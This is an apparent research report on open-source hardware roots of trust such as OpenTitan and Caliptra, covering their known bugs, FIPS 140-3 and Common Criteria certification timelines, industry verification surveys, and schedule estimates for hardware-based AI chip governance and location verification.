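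On this evidence, publishing code helps mainly when someone has a reason to examine it closely. Google's staff, paid consultants and academics looking for a publishable result had such a reason, but most of the public didn't.

AI systems could change this by making close examination cheap. Scanning OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage cost $47, and scanning the Earl Grey RTL cost $146. Three root-of-trust projects now run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 of them in four months. Attackers can scan the same public code at the same price. Developers have the advantage before tapeout, when they can repair whatever they find, but attackers may have it afterwards for any flaw in the silicon that can't be repaired.

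None of this shows that closed designs are safer, because they have no comparable public bug counts and a long list of known bugs can simply mean that people looked harder.

### Which flaws an update can repair

Whether a manufacturer can repair a flaw in chips it has already made depends mostly on where the flaw is:

| Location | Examples | Repair for existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable firmware | 37 findings in Caliptra's runtime firmware and 3 in OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage | Signed update |
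| Boot ROM | At least 10 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs | Usually none, though later firmware may limit the damage |
| RTL | 5 findings in Earl Grey and the incomplete masking in Adams Bridge | None, though firmware can sometimes avoid the faulty function |

About 50 of the 64 new findings, counting OpenPRoT's ten, are in updatable firmware. Five are in RTL. The other nine are in code for Caliptra's second controller, and some of that code belongs to a boot ROM.

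The count of ten boot ROM bugs comes from the file locations and descriptions in the study. The ten bugs include CVE-2026-11835, a possible bypass of secure boot. A company that had taped out a chip with the March 2026 code would have these bugs in every copy of the chip. It is not clear that any company did. An integrator that uses a new Caliptra release immediately gets the latest features but also the least-tested ROM. Waiting six months would give up part of the time saved by reusing Caliptra.

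Firmware can sometimes make up for a problem in hardware. Saarinen found that software using Adams Bridge needs an extra check when it verifies a signature, which the hardware documentation did not mention. Caliptra's developers had already added the check to their firmware in March 2025, and they agreed to document it. An integrator that wrote its own driver from the hardware documentation might have left the check out.

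Firmware cannot add masking to Adams Bridge, because the accelerator's logic is fixed. OpenTitan's developers chose a more flexible design for future chips. lowRISC's *A Side-Channel Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes the same signature scheme running mostly as software, with a small accelerator for masking. If researchers find a new leak in the software, an update may be able to close it, but programmable designs like this are usually slower than dedicated circuits.

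The operator also has to install the update. A cloud company normally will, because it wants its chips to be secure, but a state trying to evade an agreement might deliberately keep the vulnerable version. Attestation helps because the verifier can remove the old version from its list of approved firmware and reject reports from chips that still run it. This works only if the flaw does not let the operator forge reports or copy the chip's secret. Updating the firmware does not undo a leak of that secret.

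### From source code to a finished chip

Even a perfect review of the source code would not show that a particular chip matches that code. Differences can arise during synthesis, physical layout and manufacture. For example, synthesis software can accidentally remove a defense, or someone at the chip company or factory could deliberately add a circuit.

Attestation would not reveal an altered circuit, because it reports hashes of the firmware and does not describe the hardware. A chip with such an alteration but a genuine key could pass every check a remote verifier makes.

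Hidden memory is one example. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) that a few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change a small chip's size or power use. The memory could also stay inactive during normal operation, so software would have practically no chance of finding it. It could hold code that never appears in any measurement.

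Huang helped design the Baochip-1x, a small security chip, partly to make this kind of tampering easier to detect. Its package lets people photograph the circuits without damaging the chip, using infrared light, which passes through silicon. Individual memory cells are too small to see, but whole blocks of memory show up clearly, even with a modified USB microscope. An inspector can count the blocks and compare the number with the published source, and for the Baochip-1x the two match.

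The inspection reduces the amount of memory someone could hide from several kilobytes to what Huang estimates is a few dozen bytes. Someone able to modify the factory's own memory designs might still add one row of cells, which could hold a copy of a secret key. Huang thinks an infrared image would probably show the added row at this chip's 22-nanometer scale, but he can't rule out a row small enough to escape notice. An inspector who suspected this could check with an electron microscope, but that would destroy the chip.

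Only part of the Baochip-1x is open. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, anyone can inspect the source of every part that computes on data, but the main internal bus, the USB interface circuit and the analog parts are closed. Huang describes the closed parts as effectively wires, which should pass data on unchanged. Engineers can test whether they do, but he accepts that such tests cannot rule out a hidden function. He would have preferred a fully open chip, but estimates that the tools and factory data needed to make one competitively could take more than a decade to arrive.

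Publishing the source also let a reader examine the chip's AES block, which another company had designed. The reader commented that it seemed to use an old form of masking with weaknesses known since 2005, and recommended an approach like OpenTitan's instead. Huang had not reviewed the block and thought the criticism could well be right. The factory had already made the first chips, so concerned users would have to run AES in software. The chip has since reached many more potential testers through the badge for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, as Vedhathiri reports in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip*.

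The method would be harder to use on AI chips. Their features are much smaller than a 22-nanometer chip's, so infrared images would show less detail, and cooling hardware in their packages often covers the silicon. An inspector could concentrate on the root of trust and its connections, which occupy a tiny part of the chip. But a hidden circuit elsewhere could bypass a governance feature, for example by running computations that the usage counter doesn't record. An integrator that wants outsiders to inspect its chips this way would have to plan the layout and packaging for it before tapeout.

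## Certification rules and industry surveys of chip verification

Few buyers can read a chip's source code or take the chip apart, so most rely on certificates and on reviews by outside laboratories. Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra appears to hold a certificate under FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria, the two best-known standards for security hardware. A company that built either design into an AI chip would need its own certificate anyway, but it could reuse some of the design's tests and documents.

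### What the three schemes examine

FIPS 140-3 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, makes signatures and holds keys. US and Canadian federal agencies rely on it when they buy products to protect sensitive information. It has four levels, and only the higher ones require strong protection against physical attack. An accredited laboratory tests the module, then the government's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

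Common Criteria is an international standard for many kinds of security product. The developer states what the product protects and against which attackers, a licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national authority certifies the result. At the higher levels the laboratory attacks the chip itself, for example by inducing faults or measuring power use. The time this takes depends on the level, the country and the developer's preparation, so there appears to be no single current official figure. A year or more is a reasonable guess for a new security chip at a high level.

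The Open Compute Project's SAFE scheme produces a review and has no pass mark. Microsoft explains that it and Google helped set up a common process because security audits used to benefit only the cloud company that received them. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process. An approved laboratory first checks or writes a threat model, then reviews the product at one of three depths. Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a single component, scope 2 adds the interaction between components, and scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack. The vendor fixes what it can, the laboratory retests, and a short public report lists the remaining flaws.

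The vendor decides whether to publish that report, so a bad review may never become public. The report applies to one combination of product and firmware, but later reviews can focus on what has changed.

NCC Group's SAFE review of Caliptra's firmware took about two months, including fixes. Scope 3 work on a physical chip would probably take longer. Keysight, another approved laboratory, gives no standard duration on its page *OCP SAFE Security Evaluation* because the time depends on the scope, the product's complexity and the quality of its documentation.

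### How long a FIPS 140-3 certificate takes

NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the stages, and NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the current stage of most modules:

1. The vendor gives the module and its documents to an accredited laboratory, which tests it.
2. The laboratory submits the results with a signed recommendation, and NIST collects any fee.
3. The CMVP does a quick check, and the laboratory corrects any problems.
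4. The module waits for a reviewer.
5. Reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which answers them and sometimes tests again.
6. After a final check, the CMVP issues the certificate.

Waiting for a reviewer used to be the main delay, but the queue has become much shorter. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the CMVP had about 15 people to deal with them. The program was then aiming for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 modules. Only 12 of those with a public status were waiting for a reviewer, eight of them for less than four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had waited 11 to 15 months.

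About 70 modules were under review, none for longer than four months. Some had spent longer with the laboratories, including a Cisco router module that had been in comment resolution since January. For a well-prepared vendor, the wait for a reviewer may no longer matter much, but answering the comments can still take months.

The list gives the time each module has spent in its current stage, not the total. Two dated cases help fill this gap:

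- SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026, according to Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. Six months later it had passed the first review, but the CMVP was still considering the laboratory's answers.
- TuxCare's software module waited 207 days before its review began in April 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The review then took two days, and the laboratory spent at least 35 more on the comments.

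The government's part therefore seems to take at least six months, even with a short queue. Laboratory testing and the vendor's preparation come before that, and NIST publishes no average for either. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. That estimate assumes a wait of nearly two years before review. NIST's list no longer shows a wait that long, so 18 to 30 months is probably too high for a module entering the queue now.

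The queue could lengthen again if submissions rise. NIST (2026) acknowledges that reviews have historically struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the process.

### What carries over from a block to a finished chip

A FIPS 140-3 certificate depends on separate tests of a module's algorithms and its source of randomness. For example, Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic software, received an algorithm certificate for a new version of its module in early 2026. It had finished the functional tests too, but could not submit the module because it was still waiting for a certificate for its source of randomness.

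Algorithm tests check that a block gives the right outputs for known inputs. An integrator that leaves the block unchanged can reuse the tests and possibly some of the results. But an algorithm certificate also records the environments in which the implementation ran, so a new chip may need a new entry even if its logic is the same. The Geomys certificate has 3,366 rows because it covers many algorithms in many environments.

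Random number generators are harder to reuse, because their physical noise sources behave differently depending on the manufacturing process and the chip layout. Integrators can keep Caliptra's digital logic for processing the noise, but they have to show that their own noise source is unpredictable enough.

| Evidence | What an integrator may reuse | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm tests | Test cases and perhaps results for unchanged logic | Test changed logic and new environments |
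| Randomness assessment | The digital design and its documents | Assess its own noise source |
| SAFE review | Findings on unchanged firmware | Commission a review of its changes and its own firmware |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | Documents and design evidence | Take its own implementation through the laboratory and the CMVP |
| Common Criteria certificate | Some design and test evidence | Have its own product evaluated |

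The integrator may not have to certify the whole AI chip. The November list includes modules from Kioxia, Micron and Samsung that are "sub-chips", meaning security subsystems inside larger storage controllers. An AI chipmaker could presumably certify only its root of trust in the same way. This would keep the evaluation small, but the certificate would not cover a usage counter or license check outside the root of trust.

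Validating a block once may not cover later uses of it, even by the company that designed it. Qualcomm has two entries on the list for its Crypto Engine Core and two for its random-number generator, presumably for different chips or versions.

A laboratory can reduce the repetition by using the same evidence for more than one scheme. Keysight offers to combine SAFE with EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme, and claims "significant" savings in time and cost. However, Keysight sells these services and gives no figures.

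### What "CMVP capable" means

CHIPS Alliance's slides describe Caliptra as "NIST CAVP ready and CMVP capable", where CAVP is NIST's program for testing algorithms. CHIPS Alliance also lists version 1.0 as capable of level 1, the lowest of the four FIPS levels. These phrases mean that the developers expect a properly built chip could pass, not that one has passed.

No module on NIST's November list has Caliptra or OpenTitan in its name. This is weak evidence that nobody is seeking a certificate for either, because vendors can choose not to be listed, eight entries are hidden, and a chipmaker would probably list a module under its own product's name. Google and Microsoft each have several modules on the list, but readers cannot tell from the names what those modules contain.

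The summary of an October 2026 conference talk by Marvell and Altera engineers describes Caliptra as a "FIPS-certified" source of keys for other parts of a chip. The phrase probably describes a goal, because the talk was about a proposed architecture and the summary identifies no certificate. According to CHIPS Alliance, Samsung engineers were due to discuss gaps between FIPS requirements and the storage-drive key management added in Caliptra 2.1 at the same event, so some uses of Caliptra apparently still need work to meet those requirements.

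Caliptra's best outside credential is its SAFE review. CHIPS Alliance lists the RTL, boot ROM and firmware as audited, but NCC Group's 2023 review largely excluded the RTL, so any claim that the hardware was audited has to rest on a different audit. OpenTitan's nearest equivalent is Fraunhofer AISEC's testing of its chips, which, like the SAFE review, did not produce a certificate.

### European rules for a root of trust inside a larger chip

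The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. lowRISC has summarized the European Commission's guidance on how the act affects chips.

The act has stricter categories for some security products, but under the guidance, a product's core function determines its category. An AI accelerator would therefore not become a "critical" product merely because it contained OpenTitan. An integrator worried about reclassification would have one less reason to leave out the root of trust, but the accelerator would still have to meet the requirements that apply to it as a product.

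Under these rules, a company that sells a chip containing lowRISC's designs counts as the manufacturer and has most of the legal duties, while lowRISC has lighter duties as a non-commercial "steward" of open source. The chip and the firmware supplied to operate it, including the boot ROM, count as a single product, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an assessment of the RTL alone.

Manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a reused component have to report it to the maintainer and share any fix they develop. This could improve open designs over time, because companies would otherwise have some reason to keep fixes to themselves.

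A manufacturer can keep selling a chip designed before December 2027 without changing the hardware if it documents that the existing security is adequate. But manufacturers generally may not ship products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and public bug lists make these harder to overlook. An integrator with an early Caliptra boot ROM might therefore have to show that its chip is unaffected or that its firmware limits the damage.

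lowRISC presents all this as an advantage of open source, and it benefits if chipmakers agree. It plans to publish machine-readable lists of components in 2027 and expects these to reduce integrators' work "drastically", but there is no experience yet to support this.

### The 2026 survey of chip projects

Certification begins late in a project, when many projects are already behind schedule. The main public data on these delays come from a survey that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, published in September 2026, has 604 participants, of whom 320 work on chips whose circuits are fixed at manufacture and 284 on FPGAs, which engineers can reprogram afterward. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from projects on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators.

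The survey's 5% rate of first-silicon success covers only manufactured chips. Most projects were behind schedule. Verification took an average of 49% of project time on manufactured chips, according to Siemens Verification Academy.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Behind schedule | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | – | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | Sample provider |
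| 2026 | 5% | Most | Sample provider |

The success rates before 2026 and the 75% figure come from a Siemens executive quoted in Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The 66% figure comes from Siemens EDA's *Part 12*, which covers the 2022 results.

The long decline in this table is less certain than it looks because Siemens EDA changed how it recruits survey participants. Until 2022, it recruited from lists that included members of its own training site. Since 2024, it has used a company that finds participants and checks their experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. The new method seems to have reached more people responsible for whole systems, who may count problems that a verification engineer would not.

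The fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026 is more reliable because the method stayed the same. Five percent is 16 of the 320 people surveyed. A random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, much less than the fall. But the respondents were not a random sample of the world's chip projects, so a different mix of projects could account for part of the change.

The change in recruitment also makes comparisons of the share of time spent on verification unreliable. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* put that share at about 70% in the 2022 survey, but the lower figure since then doesn't show that verification has become much quicker. The two figures may also measure different things.

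### Causes and length of respins

Logic and functional errors were the most common cause of respins in 2022, followed by problems with analog circuits, power use, clocking and manufacturing yield. Logic and functional errors were still the leading cause in 2024, but Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were becoming more common. According to Siemens, survey participants in 2026 again named logic errors as a major cause, along with firmware, security, power and timing.

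No single explanation for the fall in success stands out. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* points to growing complexity, customization and the move from single chips to packages containing several. All three apply to large AI accelerators. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the problem is worse among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud companies.

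A respin is also not always a sign of failure, as Earl Grey's second tapeout shows. Some survey participants had probably planned their respins. If so, the 95% that missed first-silicon success includes chips that worked reasonably well the first time.

There appears to be no good public figure for how long a respin typically takes. SemiWiki says only that one can cost millions of dollars and delay a product "by months". That depends on what has to change. If engineers can fix a fault by changing only the wiring, the factory may be able to finish wafers it has held back with their transistors already made. Changing the transistors requires new wafers, which usually spend about three months or more in an advanced factory. Engineers also have to find the fault, correct it, repeat the tests and validate the new chips. About three to six months for a wiring change and six to twelve for a full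 respin seem plausible, but these ranges are estimates, not survey results.

### Whether AI tools have shortened verification

Most chip teams now use AI, but there is little measured evidence of how many months it saves them. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, while only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The survey's definition includes older machine-learning methods, so the 82.8% figure does not measure the use of recent AI agents. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) finds that teams use AI mainly to trace faults, write tests and analyze coverage.

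Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. These firsthand reports are useful, but they do not measure time saved. Siemens EDA recommends that teams start measuring outcomes such as the time it takes to find a fault's cause, which suggests that many do not yet do so.

Vendors make much larger claims. The headline of Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*, from August 2026, cites a reduction of up to ten times. Siemens sells the tools, and "up to" could refer to the best result on a single task. OpenAI and Broadcom's nine-month schedule to tapeout for Jalapeño is better evidence because it comes from a real chip. But it is one project with unusual resources, and nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI.

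First-silicon success could have fallen even if AI tools help, because chips that reached the factory by 2026 often began before the current tools existed, and harder designs could have offset any improvement. AI models have improved so quickly during 2026 that even a September survey may understate what a project starting now could save. AI tools will probably save less time in the factory and in physical testing than in writing RTL and tests.

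### Applying the figures to one security block

The survey gives a reasonable base rate for a whole chip. Someone planning an AI accelerator with governance features should expect to need at least one respin and to finish late, whether or not the chip contains an open root of trust.

The survey gives no first-silicon success rate for a block that occupies a tiny part of the chip. If 95% of projects miss first-silicon success, that does not mean a root of trust has a 95% chance of causing a respin, because one serious fault anywhere on the chip counts as a miss, and that fault could be in any of hundreds of other blocks.

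The 2022 results slightly support reuse, because reused blocks contributed less to functional flaws than new design errors did. But they do not show how much of each chip was reused, so they do not give a failure rate per block. Security blocks are also unusual because they can work perfectly in ordinary use and still be vulnerable to attack.

Many serious faults arise where parts connect. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a finished product can fail even when every block has passed its own tests. For Caliptra, a likely place for such a fault is the connection through which the host sends its measurements. Each integrator has to design and test this connection itself.

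A fault in the root of trust may also add little delay if the chip needs a respin for another reason, because engineers can fix both problems at once, provided they find the security fault in time. They are less likely to find it in time if it does not affect normal operation and only a laboratory's attack tests would reveal it. Researchers would need integrators' records of which faults caused each respin, and when engineers found them, to estimate the delay caused by the root of trust itself. No company that has integrated OpenTitan or Caliptra appears to have published such records.

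## Schedule estimates in proposals for AI chip governance

Proposals for governing AI chips need a root of trust, which OpenTitan and Caliptra provide. Most also need hardware that can observe what an AI chip is computing and sometimes stop it, and the two projects provide very little of that. In the most detailed published schedule, chips with built-in governance hardware take roughly four to eight years to replace those without it at the frontier of AI. Firmware and software changes could arrive much sooner but would be easier to defeat.

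### What the proposals ask for

James Petrie and Onni Aarne give an unusually full list of requirements in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which they wrote for ARIA, a British government research agency. The system they describe has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors an AI accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. They set 25 goals for the system, including accurate timekeeping and compatibility with data-center cooling.

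One of Petrie and Aarne's examples is a usage report that counts the computing behind an AI model. Accelerators exchange results during training, which complicates the count. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running tally on A would reach 5,000 because it would count A's 2,000 operations twice. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed and send the whole list with the data. For each accelerator, the receiver keeps the higher of its own figure and the one it was sent, which avoids double counting. For a million accelerators the list takes about 30 megabytes, nearly 60 times the memory that Caliptra sets aside for firmware.

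An operator could still bring in results from an earlier training run and pass them off as ordinary data. To prevent this, the system would log a hash of everything that enters the cluster, and an auditor would have to confirm that the data was genuine or at least several months old. Splitting one large run into many small ones would therefore be slow.

Petrie and Aarne want the chip to accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, for example three governments out of five, so that no single party can impose or remove restrictions. OpenTitan and Caliptra already give signing roles to both a manufacturer and an owner, but neither appears to offer a general *k*-of-*n* rule. The chipmaker would have to put the rule in the boot ROM, or divide the signing key so that several parties must cooperate to use it. If the rule were only in replaceable firmware, whoever signs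 that firmware could install a version without it.

Operators may not want to install an update that restricts them. One solution is to require a license that expires, and have the chip stop working until it receives a new one. Each license would also specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run. If licenses last three months, an operator can ignore an update for up to three months, but much shorter licenses would be a nuisance to honest operators. The chip also needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back. Counting operating cycles instead would be simpler, but an operator could leave chips idle and save the permitted use for later.

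Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these requirements with the two open designs. Their documentation suggests the following:

| Function | OpenTitan | Caliptra 2.x | What a chipmaker would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | Supplies | Supplies | A trustworthy connection to the accelerator's own firmware |
| Signed updates | Supplies | Supplies | A way to make operators install them |
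| Approval by several parties | In part | In part | A *k*-of-*n* rule that no single signer can remove |
| Usage reports | In part; can sign them | In part; can sign them | A counter that can see the accelerator's work |
| Expiring licenses | In part; can check signatures | In part; can also control resets | License logic and a reliable way to stop the accelerator |
| Trusted clock | In part; has timers | In part; has timers | A clock that keeps running when the power is off |
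| Access to workload data | Lacks | Lacks | A connection to the accelerator's memory or network |
| Encryption of network traffic at full speed | Lacks | Lacks | Dedicated hardware |
| Tamper protection | In part; has sensors and alerts | Mostly lacks; left to integrators | A sealed enclosure |

Processing speed is another large gap. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, a recent Nvidia accelerator, so that it could recheck samples of the work. The older H100 can do about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second, and 1/192 of that is about 10 trillion. A small control processor running at 1 GHz does roughly 1 billion, about 10,000 times too few. Petrie and Aarne accept that a slower processor could work, but OpenTitan or Caliptra could probably serve only as the secure core of a guarantee processor, with faster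 hardware beside it.

### Where the 3.7 to 7.9 years come from

Petrie and Aarne's main estimate covers hardware built into the accelerator or its circuit board. It starts when manufacturers begin active work and is the sum of two ranges:

(1 to 4 years to change all leading accelerator designs) + (2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of frontier use) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

They call the first range a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, so they rely on unnamed sources who say a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. One year seems optimistic for anything beyond a small addition to a chip already in development. The closest comparison among the open designs is Darjeeling, which took 23 months from its early release to Rivos's provisioning announcement. That is within the range, but it is one case, and Rivos had helped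 develop the design.

The second range, which comes from the AI research institute Epoch AI, is better supported by data. It is measured from the launch of a new generation of chips. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, the total grows about ninefold in 2.7 years and 26-fold in 3.9 years. Even if nobody retired an old chip, the chips installed at the start would supply only about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years.

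The calculation depends on growth continuing. If companies bought new chips more slowly, the old ones would matter for longer. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would by then need a significant share of the world's electricity. Older chips could also remain dangerous after they are no longer useful at the frontier, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. An agreement that covered more than the largest projects would have to deal with those chips some other way.

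The sum is best read as a range of scenarios. Its low end holds only if every leading manufacturer finishes within a year and old chips lose their importance at the fastest rate consistent with Epoch AI's data. It also leaves little time to design the guarantee processor, unless that work is already well advanced when the manufacturers begin.

### The work needed to design the processor

For a project run by outsiders with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, Petrie and Aarne estimate the work in person-years:

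| Part of the project | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Study of existing processors | 2 to 4 |
| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10 to 40 |
| Method for recording and checking computations | About 24 |
| Automated checks of the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for advanced ones |

These estimates add up to 42 person-years at the low end, with only basic checks, and more than 90 at the high end. Petrie and Aarne don't explain how they arrived at the figures, so the figures are probably expert guesses. They suggest surveying open designs, such as OpenTitan, that could serve as a foundation for the processor.

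The estimate of 10 to 40 person-years looks low for a new security processor and more reasonable for one that starts from OpenTitan. OpenTitan has not published its total labor, but about 140 people had contributed by its first RTL freeze. If only 20 of them had worked full-time for the 43 months after the launch, the project would have taken about 72 person-years. The guarantee processor would need many of OpenTitan's features, including secure boot, two processors running in lockstep, a random-number generator and protection against induced faults.

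Person-years are also a poor guide to calendar time. A team of 20 could in principle do 20 person-years of work in one year, but engineers can't finish testing the chip's logic until it is written, and hiring more staff won't get samples back from the factory sooner. The estimate is for design, and it's unclear whether it includes the manufacturing, attack tests and outside audits that Petrie and Aarne also recommend.

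### Adding hardware to existing accelerators

Retrofitting could avoid the wait for new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a guarantee processor in the network card, which handles communication between servers. The card can block or encrypt data as well as observe it, and it can read the accelerator's memory directly. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's network cards with its own in some Nvidia systems, so companies other than the accelerator maker can supply this part. The new card would have to encrypt 800 gigabits a second or more.

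However, the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack-sized NVL72 system exchange data with each other over separate links that bypass the network cards. A guarantee processor on the card would have to monitor those exchanges by reading the GPUs' memory, and a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify what it reads.

The server-management module is easier to replace because the accelerators' performance depends less on it. It already measures power use and may be able to read accelerator memory, but no workload data normally passes through it, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings. Caliptra has also made its most visible progress in server-management chips. ASPEED and Axiado both make chips that support it, so a retrofit project could start from manufactured hardware.

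Petrie and Aarne think retrofits or firmware updates could be in use within two to four years if integration proves easy. If it doesn't, everyone would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the feature in.

Petrie and Aarne want a tamper-evident enclosure, which would show inspectors that someone had opened it, within one to three years. Engineers could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, although people have found ways to defeat some older seals. A tamper-responsive enclosure would disable the accelerator before an intruder could reach the secrets inside. Such enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices, but an AI accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the barrier. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

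### Using the processors that chips already have

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that a firmware update could potentially add support for expiring licenses to existing AI chips within a year, if the chips have three common features. Firmware verification stops the operator from removing the license check, and rollback protection stops them from reinstalling older firmware that lacks it. Secure memory that keeps its contents without power lets the chip record which licenses it has used. According to Petrie, public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three.

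Nvidia's chips also have processors that could run such firmware. Each GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, the open instruction set that OpenTitan's Ibex core also uses. Some of these cores serve as the GPU's system processor, which has access to the whole chip, including the memory controllers. A separate root of trust would need new connections to get the same access.

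The firmware route has three weaknesses. The first is physical attack. An operator who disturbs the supply voltage during the signature check may get a chip without suitable defenses to accept altered firmware. Second, someone has to install the first update on chips already in the field, and an operator who expects to lose by it will refuse. Third, the route requires trust in Nvidia, which would have to write or at least sign the firmware, and in a proprietary chip that a rival government could not fully inspect. That may be acceptable for export controls, since the US government mainly has to trust an American company. It is a much bigger problem for an agreement between rivals, and the strongest reason to use an open design even if it takes longer.

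Software on the server's main processor could be ready even sooner. Modern processors can sign a record of the software they loaded, and companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security use this to document how a developer trained a model. An auditor can use the record to check a claim about past computing, but the method cannot enforce a limit because the developer can still run other work without a record.

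Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so their plan does not depend on any one of these routes. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. States could begin with some of these layers while chip hardware was still in development, but many of the technologies are untested.

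### Whether the 2027 target is still realistic

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so companies could include it in the huge data centers planned for 2025 to 2030. They worried that developers might still be using the same hardware when more dangerous AI arrived.

For built-in hardware, that target is now out of reach. No one appears to have publicly announced a finished guarantee processor, and no major accelerator maker has named a chip that contains OpenTitan or Caliptra. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to reach tapeout with Jalapeño, a schedule that already reflects heavy use of AI tools, and OpenTitan took eight months to get from tapeout to validated samples. A team that started now and matched both times would have tested chips in about May 2028, and mass production would come later. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, manufacturers that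 began in December 2026 would displace older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034.

A retrofit during 2027 is also unlikely, except perhaps as a trial. Firmware licensing and software checks could still meet the date because they use existing chips, but they would achieve only some of the 25 goals.

Missing the target may matter less than Petrie and Aarne feared. If total computing power keeps growing 2.3-fold each year, chips installed before 2028 will provide a small share of it by the early 2030s. The delay would do the most harm if growth slowed sharply, because the world would then keep using data centers built without the new hardware.

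### What chipmakers object to

Most of the public debate has been about the Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill that focuses on where exported chips are. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. Unpredictable delays in signing make the result less precise, so the speed of the root of trust matters.

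In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association and other trade groups had asked in an earlier letter for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

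Supporters answer that the technology already works. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that the trade groups want proof at global scale before deployment, which only deployment could provide. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account is secondhand, and Nvidia put nothing to that effect in writing.

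Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 it announced, without giving a start date, that cloud companies outside the US that specialize in AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the location and identity of chips. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country. This shows that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it is little evidence of whether the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

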